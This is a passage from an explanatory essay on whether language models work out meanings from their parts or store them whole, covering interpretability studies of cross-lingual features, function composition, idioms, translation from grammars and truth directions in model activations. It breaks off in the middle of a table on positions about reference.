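A model with a shared representation of a concept should be able to use it for more than translation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in each language they used. Together these activated features for largeness, and the model then produced the word in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of these features across languages than a smaller model did.

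Shared features also seem to depend on what a text is about. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared the features active in English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of matching paragraphs had more features in common than the first sentences. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had fewer in common than the first. If the overlap came only from features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text, both comparisons should have shown the same trend.

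A model that stored only word pairs would need more lists for antonyms and definitions, and nothing would lead it to represent negation similarly in English and Chinese. Stored pairs therefore poorly explain how the models tested translate common nouns, although the models may use them for some words. Brinton and colleagues argue for a shared space but still expect models to have some mechanisms specific to translation.

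The shared code could still be one more language in a compact translation manual, a language whose words are vectors. The models' success with antonyms and definitions shows that a word's vector is linked to more than the word's translations, but those other links are also to words.

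## Are combined meanings worked out from their parts or stored whole?

A model can have one shared state for each word and still store the information it needs about a combination of words as a single unit. If it instead works out the combination from its parts, it should produce intermediate results that researchers may be able to see.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for such results. They wrote each task as g(f(x)), which means applying f to the input x and then g to the output. In one task, f gives the antonym of an English word and g translates it into Spanish, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". In another, f gives the director of a film and g gives a person's year of birth, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then 1942. The other sixteen tasks include adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, and naming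 the chief executive of the company that makes a product. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, usually with no description of the task.

To turn "bogus" into "auténtico", a model that composes must first find f(x), which is "authentic". Khandelwal and Pavlick call it direct processing when a model skips this step, as it can if it has stored a suitable list of word pairs.

### Knowing both steps and failing the combination

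In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed questions that combined two facts, even when they knew both facts. They called this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on newer models by counting how often a model got the combination wrong when it had got each step right separately. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. They tested other models on four of the tasks.

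| Models compared | Gap in the first (%) | Gap in the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49 | 18 |

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. The reasoning models could also write out intermediate steps before answering, so their smaller gaps don't show that they combine the steps better internally. Some failures may have come from guessing the task wrongly. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a gap remained, but it shrank faster as models got larger.

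This kind of gap could occur if a model relies on a stored list that includes both steps but not their combination. It could also occur if the model composes the answer but runs out of layers. Eden Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that models resolve the two steps in different layers and at different positions in the text. A model might identify Scorsese only in a late layer, after the layers that could have retrieved his year of birth. Biran's team repaired some failures by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could attempt the second step again.

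### Looking for the middle step

To see how models reach correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how highly it ranked the input, the middle step and the final answer. They scored each by the reciprocal of its rank, so a word ranked tenth scores 1/10. They measured how visible the middle step was by its highest score at any layer. They used only examples in which the model could do each step separately, and dropped six tasks because Llama 3 3B got fewer than ten of the combinations right.

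Averaged over all the correct answers, the input was most visible in the earliest layers, the middle step in later ones, and the final answer later still, as one would expect of a model that composes. But the tasks differed greatly. The English antonym became visible before the Spanish word in nearly every example of the antonym task, while the director's name became visible before the year in almost no example of the film task. Even tasks with the same structure could differ. For example, adding 10 and doubling produced a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling.

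In 82% of examples, the middle step scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and in four other models the figure ranged from 77% to 85%. The visibility of the middle step accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22). Models often gave the right answer with no visible middle step, and in some tasks the middle step was clearly visible even when the final answer was wrong.

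Khandelwal and Pavlick checked these results with a second decoding method. They copied the state into a prompt in which every token appears twice, to get the model to repeat whatever the state represented. The patterns were broadly similar.

The researchers also copied internal states from one run to another. Suppose the model is finding the Spanish for the antonym of "bogus" in one run, and the German for the antonym of "excessive" (that is, "insufficient") in another. The researchers took the state in which "insufficient" was most visible and copied it into the Spanish run. If this state contains the antonym and the model uses it, the Spanish for "insufficient" should become more likely, even though it is the answer to neither question.

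In the antonym tasks, the score for that answer rose by 0.20 on average, while the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. The score for the German word rose by 0.24, so the copied state also contained either the German answer or information about which language to use. The effects were smaller for questions about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap mainly transferred the other run's final answer. These results show that the model uses the middle step in the antonym tasks, but it is less certain that it does so in the other tasks.

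### When one offset fits a whole task

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked why a model would compose in one task and answer directly in another. They found that direct processing was more common in tasks that they describe as "translations". The word has its geometrical sense here, in which a translation moves every point by the same distance in the same direction. It has nothing to do with translating between languages. A task counts as a good translation if there is one vector t such that, for every input,

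embedding of x + t ≈ output vector of g(f(x))

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted t on 100 examples from each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better it worked, the less visible the middle step was (r² = 0.65). The average r² over several models was about the same, but with the second decoding method r² fell to 0.30. They suggest that a model treats a relation as basic if training has given it a good representation of that relation, and composes otherwise.

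There is another possible reason for the correlation. The best-fitting t is the average output vector minus the average embedding, so the prediction for an input is

average output vector + (embedding of x − average embedding)

If all the answers in a task have similar output vectors, this prediction will be close to all of them for any input. Directors' years of birth are similar because most begin with "19", whereas the Spanish antonyms vary much more. The fit may therefore partly measure how similar the answers are. A constant offset also can't explain how the model gets a particular year right, since it can separate 1942 from 1946 only if the vectors for the two film titles already contain that difference.

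### Is an invisible middle step a missing one?

The logit lens can find an intermediate step only if it resembles an output word, and for longer names Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token, which for the director of *Cape Fear* would be roughly "Martin". A model could represent Scorsese with a vector that gives access to facts about him without making "Martin" a more likely output. An antonym is a single ordinary word, so the lens can detect it much more easily. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that their methods can decode only some of what the activations represent.

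Two other considerations suggest a hidden middle step in the film task. First, few texts mention a director's year of birth next to the title of one of his films, so the model is unlikely to have learned a separate pair for every film it gets right. Second, other researchers have found middle steps in chains of facts, using prompts that spell out the relations, such as "The mother of the singer of…". However, Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations out to avoid nudging the model towards composing, and the same model might process the two kinds of prompt differently.

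Davies's test of revision would answer this question better than decoding. If a researcher edited the model so that it placed Scorsese's birth in 1950, a model that first identifies a film's director and then recalls his birth year should change its answer for all of Scorsese's films at once. A model that stores the birth year separately with each film should still answer 1942.

Even then, the result would bear only indirectly on the meanings of sentences. To know what would make "The director of *Cape Fear* was born in 1942" true, a reader needs to understand its words and how they combine, but she doesn't need to know who directed the film. Identifying Scorsese is part of finding out whether the sentence is true. A model could store the director's birth year for every film and still work out the sentence's meaning from its parts. The antonym task is more directly about meaning, but only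 the meaning of single words.

### What a fluent speaker stores

Some combinations can't be worked out from their parts. The French idiom "casser sa pipe" literally means to break one's pipe, but it is also a way of saying "to die". Axioms for its separate words would yield only the broken pipe, so a truth theory for the French fragment would need a further axiom:

- A7. A name N + "casse sa pipe" is true if and only if what N refers to dies.

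A7 treats "casse sa pipe" as a single verb, which combines with any name just as "dort" does. A French speaker has to memorise the idiom, but she still works out the meaning of "Robert casse sa pipe" from the name and the idiom. A competent model should therefore store some phrases and compose others, so finding a stored phrase in a model is no evidence that it looks up whole sentences.

Models also have to store units whole because their tokens are often smaller than words. Llama 2 divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so the model can't compose the word's meaning from theirs.

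Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether models rebuild words split into several tokens as units. They gave Llama 2 7B a text containing such a word, saved the vector at the word's last token, and put this one vector into a new prompt where they asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the fifth to seventh layers, the model wrote out all the tokens of the original word up to 64% of the time. It reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. Some of the other 22.6% may not be stored as units, or the model may store them in a form that this prompt can't recover.

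The model's vectors also seemed to distinguish real words from nonsense. Kaplan and colleagues made nonsense words by shuffling tokens between real ones, and a simple classifier given the last token's vector told the two apart with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, so the classifier wasn't just detecting tokens that often occur together. For 85% of the words, an MLP added something to the vector that favoured the whole word before that word became recognisable in the residual stream, which looks like retrieval from a store.

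Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate the process in the same model more precisely. In layer 1, attention carries information from the earlier pieces of an English word to its last piece, and the MLP combines this with the last piece's own embedding. They could predict from the early layers alone whether the model had successfully assembled a word.

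Names and some longer expressions may go through the same process. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, as if the model had replaced the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

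Feucht and colleagues then used this drop to list the units that each model stores. Llama 2's list included many plausible items, but it contained less than 2% of the multi-token words in the texts they analysed, and Llama 3's contained about 0.1%. The drop may be a sign of storage, but it can't yet show whether a model stores a particular phrase.

### Translation models that break the pipe

A model that worked out every meaning from its parts would translate idioms literally. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied how often this happens in seven small models that each translate English into one European language. They used about 37,000 sentences containing expressions such as "kick the bucket", some meant literally and some as idioms. They counted a translation as word for word if it literally translated one of the expression's key words, such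 as "bucket".

When the expression was meant as an idiom, the models still translated it word for word 76% to 82% of the time, so they erred towards composing too much. In the remaining cases, which Dankers and colleagues call paraphrases, the models treated the idiom more as a unit. The idiom's words attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence, and the part of the model that writes the translation attended less to the idiom's individual words.

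Dankers and colleagues then tried to make the models translate idioms compositionally. They trained fifty linear classifiers in succession to distinguish idioms the model would paraphrase from those it would translate literally, and removed the information the classifiers relied on from the model's activations. Between 27% and 40% of the paraphrases then became literal. For example, the Dutch model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" with a phrase meaning "we don't agree", but after the intervention it produced one meaning "we see no eye against eye".

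The study's own control weakens the apparent conclusion that the activations mark an idiom as a unit and that the model uses the mark. When Dankers and colleagues removed information about how common the expression's words are, 27% to 34% of the paraphrases became literal, nearly as many as in the original intervention. The intervention therefore shows that idiomatic translations are easily disrupted and that the model then falls back on composing, but it doesn't identify the state that stores the idiom.

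### Storing what could be composed

People also store phrases that they could easily build from their parts. English speakers pronounce "don't" less fully in the common phrase "I don't know" than in the rarer "I don't go", which would be hard to explain if they built both from the same stored "don't". In a 2009 experiment, listeners pressed a button when they heard "up". They responded faster when it followed a verb in a fairly common phrase than in a rare one, but slower again in the most common phrases, perhaps because "up" had become harder to separate from the whole.

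Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, looked for a similar effect in models. They trained probes to recognise the vector for "up" when it is a preposition, then applied them to thousands of phrases like "pick up". In all four text models they tested, which ranged from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, the probe detected "up" with less confidence when the phrase was common. Three of the models were trained on 150 million tokens, less than half the number of words a student has typically encountered.

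Common phrases such as "give up" often have meanings of their own, so the probe might have been reacting to a change of meaning. Houghton and colleagues therefore trained other probes on words like "cup" and "puppy" as well, so that these probes had to recognise the letters "up" whatever they meant. The effect of frequency remained, but the effect of how predictable "up" is after the verb became inconsistent and reversed in one model.

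These results show that "up" has a different vector in common phrases, but that doesn't mean the model stores the phrases whole. Attention gives "up" information about the verb in every phrase, and a model may have learned to use that information more when the verb is common. Only an intervention could show that "pick up" has its own state. For example, one could change what "pick" contributes and see whether the phrase keeps its meaning.

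In *Dancing with Deer* (2025), both language models and people could generalise the meaning of an invented expression after seeing it used once, but only people could reason about two such expressions in combination.

### Sentences that no list contains

Success with sentences that can't have been stored is the most direct evidence against the view that sentence meanings are stored whole. Evans's evidence from acquisition is of this kind, and Jin and Rinard used the same idea by testing their model on programs shorter than any in its training texts.

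Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen designed their 2020 benchmark, COGS, around such sentences. A network learns to turn English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. Most of the tests combine a word and a structure that both appear in training, but never together. For instance, "hedgehog" might occur in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then appear in a test as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The remaining tests use new structures. Some place a phrase like "on the table" after a subject, as in "The cake on the table burned", when such phrases follow only objects in training. Others nest clauses more deeply than any training sentence does.

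The networks that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of familiar kinds, but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations. They did worst on new structures. The low scores looked like strong evidence that such networks don't work out meanings from their parts.

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts showed that part of the difficulty came from how COGS writes its formulas. COGS numbers each variable by a word's position in the sentence, so a sentence longer than those in training needs numbers the network has rarely been trained on, even though the numbers do not affect the meaning. Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, removes such details and accepts any formula with the right meaning. Ordinary networks then made progress on the new structures, though the benchmark remained hard for them.

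Neither set of scores is strong evidence about today's large models. A model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly been trained on sentences with "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, so the tests with familiar words don't test it on new combinations. To test it on those, researchers need words or languages that it can't have seen.

### One grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with hardly any text online, but a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues found that a model could translate between English and Kalamang to some extent if the prompt contained the grammar. This suggested that models can learn a language's rules from a description and apply them.

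In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into explanations and examples (Kalamang words and sentences with English translations), then gave different parts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below use ChrF++, which works much like BLEU but also counts short sequences of letters.

| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
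|---|---|---|
| No information about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of the improvement in translation. The explanations alone led to worse translations than a plain word list. Adding them to the examples helped only with translation into Kalamang, and Aycock and colleagues found that the number of relevant words in each prompt could explain that gain. In Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some degree, the examples alone also worked about as well as the whole grammar or better.

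The model could use grammatical information for other purposes. When it had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and one with its words in the wrong order, it did best with both the examples and a list of the language's grammatical features.

Shaw, Mee and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) with a newer model, GPT-4.1, which scored 40.5 with the grammar, 54.2 with parallel sentences and 55.1 with both. They also asked a linguist to translate into Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region that he didn't know, using a grammar and a dictionary. He scored 16.0, while the model scored 15.0 with a dictionary and parallel sentences. If a trained linguist gets so little out of a grammar, the models' trouble with explanations may be due mostly to the grammars.

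The model relied on examples, but it couldn't have looked up whole sentences in them, because the test sentences were new. It had to take words and patterns from the examples and recombine them, as Evans's speaker does with her twenty words. Replacing each English word with its Kalamang equivalent scored 18.9, about ten points less than the model scored with a word list. The model must have been doing more than substituting words, though we can't tell from the scores whether it was following anything like a general rule.

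### Rules for an invented language

Petty, Goe and Linzen gave models only rules and no example sentences. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), Petty, Goe and Linzen invented pairs of languages with made-up words and put a complete grammar for each pair in the prompt. Every rule in such a grammar has two halves, one for each language. For English and Japanese, a few of the rules might be:

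- verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩
- verb → ⟨open, akemasu⟩
- object → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩

The last two rules supply the words, and the top one orders them correctly for each language. Together they pair "open the box" with "hako wo akemasu". The model received a sentence in one language and had to write its counterpart in the other, with every word correct.

With the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, GPT-5 was nearly perfect. The words were new, so the model could not have memorised their translations in training and must have applied the rules. Its accuracy fell sharply as grammars grew from hundreds of rules towards several thousand, and less sharply as sentences grew beyond twenty words. Changing the order of subject, verb and object between the two languages made hardly any difference. Most errors were wrong, missing or untranslated words, so the model apparently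 had less trouble with the rules of combination than with keeping track of a large vocabulary. Petty and colleagues conclude that models can use a grammar without example translations, contrary to what Aycock and colleagues had found with older models.

A grammar of paired rules is a recursive translation manual. GPT-5 used one to compose correct translations of sentences that weren't about anything, since the invented words had no meanings.

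Such success also does not show how the model processes languages it learned in training. It may use one mechanism to follow explicit rules in a prompt and another to read French.

### Does the rule or the list come first?

If a model learned sentences one by one and generalised later, it should at first treat each word separately and only later treat similar words alike. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for this pattern in copies of GPT-2 small saved throughout its training. They compared classes of verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun. The next noun after "gave free burritos to the" is likely to be a recipient, such as "public", whereas after "goes to the" it is likely to be a place, such as "airport".

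For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between verbs. The predictions for verbs of giving and verbs of motion began to differ about 50 training steps before the predictions for verbs within either class did. For two other classes, verbs like "speak" (with someone) and verbs like "spray" (with something), both kinds of difference began at the same time. The model never learned individual verbs first. Predictions for verbs in the same class then kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

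A simple learner built for comparison only counted which words occur with each verb. In this learner, individual verbs diverged before the classes separated, the opposite of the order in GPT-2. The order in GPT-2 therefore doesn't just reflect the training text.

This is good evidence that a list does not slowly turn into a rule, at least in one small English model. It is weaker evidence for a shared state behind each class, because Jian and Manning studied only the model's predictions. A network that could make only coarse distinctions early on might show the same order without a shared state.

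The rules that emerged also covered fewer cases than a grammarian's would. Phrases like "the person that they spoke with" and "the person that they sold the land to" have the same structure, but GPT-2 typically learned this structure at around training step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "sell". GPT-2 seems to have had a separate copy of the rule of combination for each class of verbs, much as the twenty-axiom theory of Evans's language has one for each predicate.

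Other networks do memorise first. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers repeatedly on the same limited set of arithmetic problems. The networks soon got every training problem right but still failed on new ones. Only after many more repetitions did they begin to get the new ones right too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. When Neel Nanda and colleagues examined one such network in 2023, they found that it had gradually developed a general method while still relying on memorised answers.

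The difference probably comes from the training data. A network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand problems can do well for a long time by storing the answers. A language model is trained on most sentences only once, so storing a sentence rarely helps with the next one, whereas a pattern that covers many verbs helps immediately. Storage is useful only for phrases that recur, such as "pick up".

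Grokking also shows that a network can learn to compose without having one state for each item. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained transformers on invented facts and on chains of two facts. Long after memorising the training examples, the networks learned to answer new chains, using their lower layers for the first fact and their upper layers for the second. But they couldn't combine facts they had only seen separately. Training hadn't required the networks to store those facts in both sets of layers, so the facts were available only in the lower ones.

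These networks did compose, but they needed two copies of a fact to use it in both places. Changing one copy would change the answers to some chains but not others, so a network would have two causal factors where Davies's account of a compositional speaker requires one.

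## Does anything inside a model represent truth conditions rather than one more translation?

A model that composes may still be composing in an internal code, and sentences in that code need meanings just as French sentences do. In *General Semantics* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis made this objection to linguists who described a sentence's meaning by translating it into "semantic markers", a code he called Markerese. He wrote that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", and argued that we can know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing when the sentence would be true. The translation helps only someone who already understands Markerese or can work out truth conditions for it, so a translation into Latin might serve just as well.

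The concept vectors that models use across languages look a lot like Markerese. When researchers find that a model uses one vector for "Buch", "libro" and "livre" and label it "book", they are translating it into English and relying on their own understanding of the English word.

The comparison isn't exact, because Markerese was a notation on paper. A vector in a working network has causes and effects that might connect it to more than words. A translation manual stays the same whether Claudine is asleep or awake, so a model's states would be evidence that it represents truth conditions if they varied with how things are, combined as "not", "and" and "all" require, and guided what the model did next.

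*Translating Neuralese* (2017) uses the situations in which messages are sent to translate them into English. The messages were vectors that artificial agents had learned to send each other while playing cooperative games. Ordinary machine translation matches expressions that tend to occur together in paired texts. The researchers could see the games, and human players shared the same environment as the agents, so they instead matched a vector with an English phrase if a listener would draw the same conclusions about the situation from either.

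Some philosophers reject Lewis's standard. Pietroski, defending a view he finds in Chomsky, doubts that a theory of meaning for a natural language will have theorems that state the truth conditions of its sentences. If he is right, a model that doesn't represent truth conditions might not be missing anything that speakers know about meaning.

### A direction for "true"

Researchers have mostly looked for something simpler than a truth condition, namely a state that separates true sentences from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models short statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and saved the activation at the end of each. They then computed

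t = average activation of true statements − average activation of false statements

A probe scores a new statement by how far the statement's activation lies along t, which researchers call a truth direction. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, directions learned from number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, so these directions are not tied to one topic.

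A language model is trained to predict text, so it might only separate probable sentences from improbable ones. Negation helps to rule this out because it can make the more probable sentence false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also learned a direction in the model's activations from likely and unlikely text that stated no facts. This direction did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones in some datasets where the true ones tend to be less probable.

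To test whether the models use the direction t, the researchers added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and asked the model to label each statement as true or false. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.97 in the reverse test, where the researchers subtracted it from the activations for true statements.

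However, the direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. Truth and probability are strongly correlated for the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so this intervention can't separate them as well as the probes did. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that tests on simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

### What "not" does to the direction

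Probes trained only on plain statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions, g and s. They approximated the activation at the end of a statement as

activation ≈ average for the topic + τg + τps

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g always points from false to true, while s reverses when the statement contains "not".

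For plain statements, the average difference between true and false is 2(g + s), so a probe trained on them points along g + s. For negated statements, the difference is 2(g − s). Along the probe's direction, true and false negated statements therefore differ by an amount proportional to

(g − s) · (g + s) = |g|² − |s|²

If g is longer than s, the probe still works on negated statements. If g and s are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if s is longer, it classifies true ones as false and vice versa.

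Whether s or g is longer depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on their negations. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and g for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in a similar model. By the middle layers, g dominated, and the probe also worked on negated statements.

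One explanation is that the early layers represent only that "Paris" and "France" go together, and later layers take account of "not". That would resemble a proof using axiom A5, which derives the truth condition of "not S" from that of S. But the probes don't show that the model computes the later state from the earlier one.

Truth probes seem to generalise to negated statements better in larger and more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though the threshold for success was low (any AUROC above 0.5). Their control with random weights is more convincing. On statements about kinds of animals, four types of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58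 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one.

A model can have a good truth direction and still contradict itself. Marks and Tegmark found truth directions in Llama 2 70B, among other models. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

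If true counts as 1 and false as 0, then "S and R" has the smaller of the values of S and R, and "S or R" has the larger. A sentence about all cities has the smallest value among the matching sentences about each city. A truth direction that was part of a compositional theory should follow these rules.

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on plain and negated statements, then tested it on sentences joined by "and" or "or". It was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 93.9% for plain and negated statements on new topics. The lower figure is weak evidence that the model's internal state combines two truth values, because a classifier that ignored the first half of every "and" sentence would score about 79% on those sentences. The researchers made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that both were true 50% of the time. Such a classifier would be right in those cases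 and also whenever the second half was false (29%).

For the same reason, the probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single statements could pass their test on "and" without combining anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the topics.

Poulis and colleagues found better results for "and" in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on plain statements about cities also worked well on negations and sentences with "and". They then tried sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Like "all", "exactly two" depends on how many things in a group meet a description. A probe trained on such sentences scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Even when probes were tested on the same kind of sentence they were trained on, they began to fail once the list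 had three cities.

The results for arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, despite the difference in subject. But a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer these questions, so it may have been unable to classify the harder statements as true or false. The harder statements were also longer.

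*Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested chains of truth values. Each puzzle had four to six utterances, some about the truth of others. For example, C might be "true and true", and D might claim that C is true. A reader can settle C in a first round and D in a second. In other puzzles, the utterances referred to one another in a circle, so a reader could not settle any of them round by round, although exactly one assignment of truth values was consistent.

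Bae learned truth directions from 128 arithmetic statements and used them to read four models' activations at the end of each question, before the models wrote any reasoning. The activations were further towards the right answer in the step-by-step puzzles than in the circular ones, by 0.31 standard deviations. This difference appeared mainly when one round was enough, and when there were more rounds the signal was weak and inconsistent. A truth theory has no such limit, because its proofs can have any number of steps, though a model with a fixed number of layers would eventually reach one.

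### Is there one direction, and does the model use it?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared definitional truths, facts about the world, logical truths, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

The probes failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this test, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked truth should therefore have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1, but the probes scored about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, so a general direction exists, along with others that work for only one kind of truth.

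Steering the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, but steering them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that models may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers. The direction that looks most like truth may thus have the least effect on the model's answers, although Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that some truth directions do affect a model's labels.

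### One cell or a whole column

Even a perfect truth direction would only give truth values. The table shows how three French sentences depend on who is asleep.

| Who is asleep | "Claudine dort" | "Robert dort" | "Claudine dort et Robert dort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | true | true | true |
| Only Claudine | true | false | false |
| Only Robert | false | true | false |
| Neither | false | false | false |

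A truth value is only one cell in the column of the table that gives a sentence's truth condition. If both people are asleep, a probe should label all three sentences true, so its labels for that situation can't show that the sentences differ in meaning. Four situations allow 2⁴ = 16 different columns. A label for one situation leaves eight of them possible, and only labels for all four identify the column.

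Statements about cities test only one situation, since Paris is in France every time. To test whether a model represents truth conditions, researchers have to vary the situation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) did this by putting supporting or contradicting premises before a sentence. In four models, the premises moved the sentence's representation along the truth direction. Moving the premises' representations along that direction showed that their positions partly determine the sentence's position, so the model uses one truth value in working out another. But irrelevant context also moved the sentence's representation considerably, which shouldn't happen if the direction tracks only what would make the sentence true.

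Li and colleagues' experiment with beakers and the propositional-probe experiments with people and countries also varied the situation. But in all these studies, the model received the situation as text, as it did with the grids in Jin and Rinard's experiment. How much that matters depends on what a model can learn from text and on what reference requires.

### What a learner can get from text

William Merrill and colleagues studied the first question mathematically in 2021. They imagined a learner that sees only text but can find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as a programmer's code might assert that two quantities are equal. They asked whether this learner could represent every expression in a way that shows which expressions have the same value.

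If no expression changes its value with context, the learner can represent all expressions with the same value in the same way. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first that has the same value. For example, if "4" is the first expression with its value, then "4" stands for itself, "2 + 2" and "3 + 1". The learner can now identify equal expressions, but it has only replaced expressions with other expressions, like the translation into Markerese that Lewis criticised.

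Merrill and colleagues proved that if values can change with context, no algorithm can do even this for some classes of languages. An algorithm must stop after a finite number of questions, and two languages can give the same answers to all of them but differ in a context those questions didn't cover. The proof rules out only exact success in every case, so a model could still succeed approximately on the sentences people use.

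Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 by training models on an artificial language with "T", "F", "and", "or" and "not". Every training sentence equated two expressions with the same truth value. The models learned to tell which expressions were equal when each expression kept its value in every context, but did worse when values depended on context. Language models available then also had trouble with natural-language sentences that have this kind of context dependence. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to one man.

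The models' success in the first language is limited to recovering which expressions share a denotation. They didn't recover what the denotation is, because the training text doesn't determine which symbol stands for truth. Suppose "T" means false, "F" means true, "and" means or, and "or" means and. Every expression then has the opposite value, so any two that were equal are still equal. For example, "T and F = F" now means that false or true equals true, which is correct. Every training sentence is therefore correct on both readings.

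### Five positions on reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on linguistic form can't grasp meaning, however much text it is trained on (summarised in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to predict their messages. The octopus can join in their small talk, but it has never met the things they write about, so it can't help when one of them faces a bear. On this view, a model's vectors have meaning only for an outside interpreter.

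Today's models can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal of it. This undermines the octopus thought experiment as a prediction of how models behave, but not its point about reference, since a model could produce the advice by linking words only to other words.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. He separates inferential meaning, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from reference, which relates words to things.

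| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | no | no |
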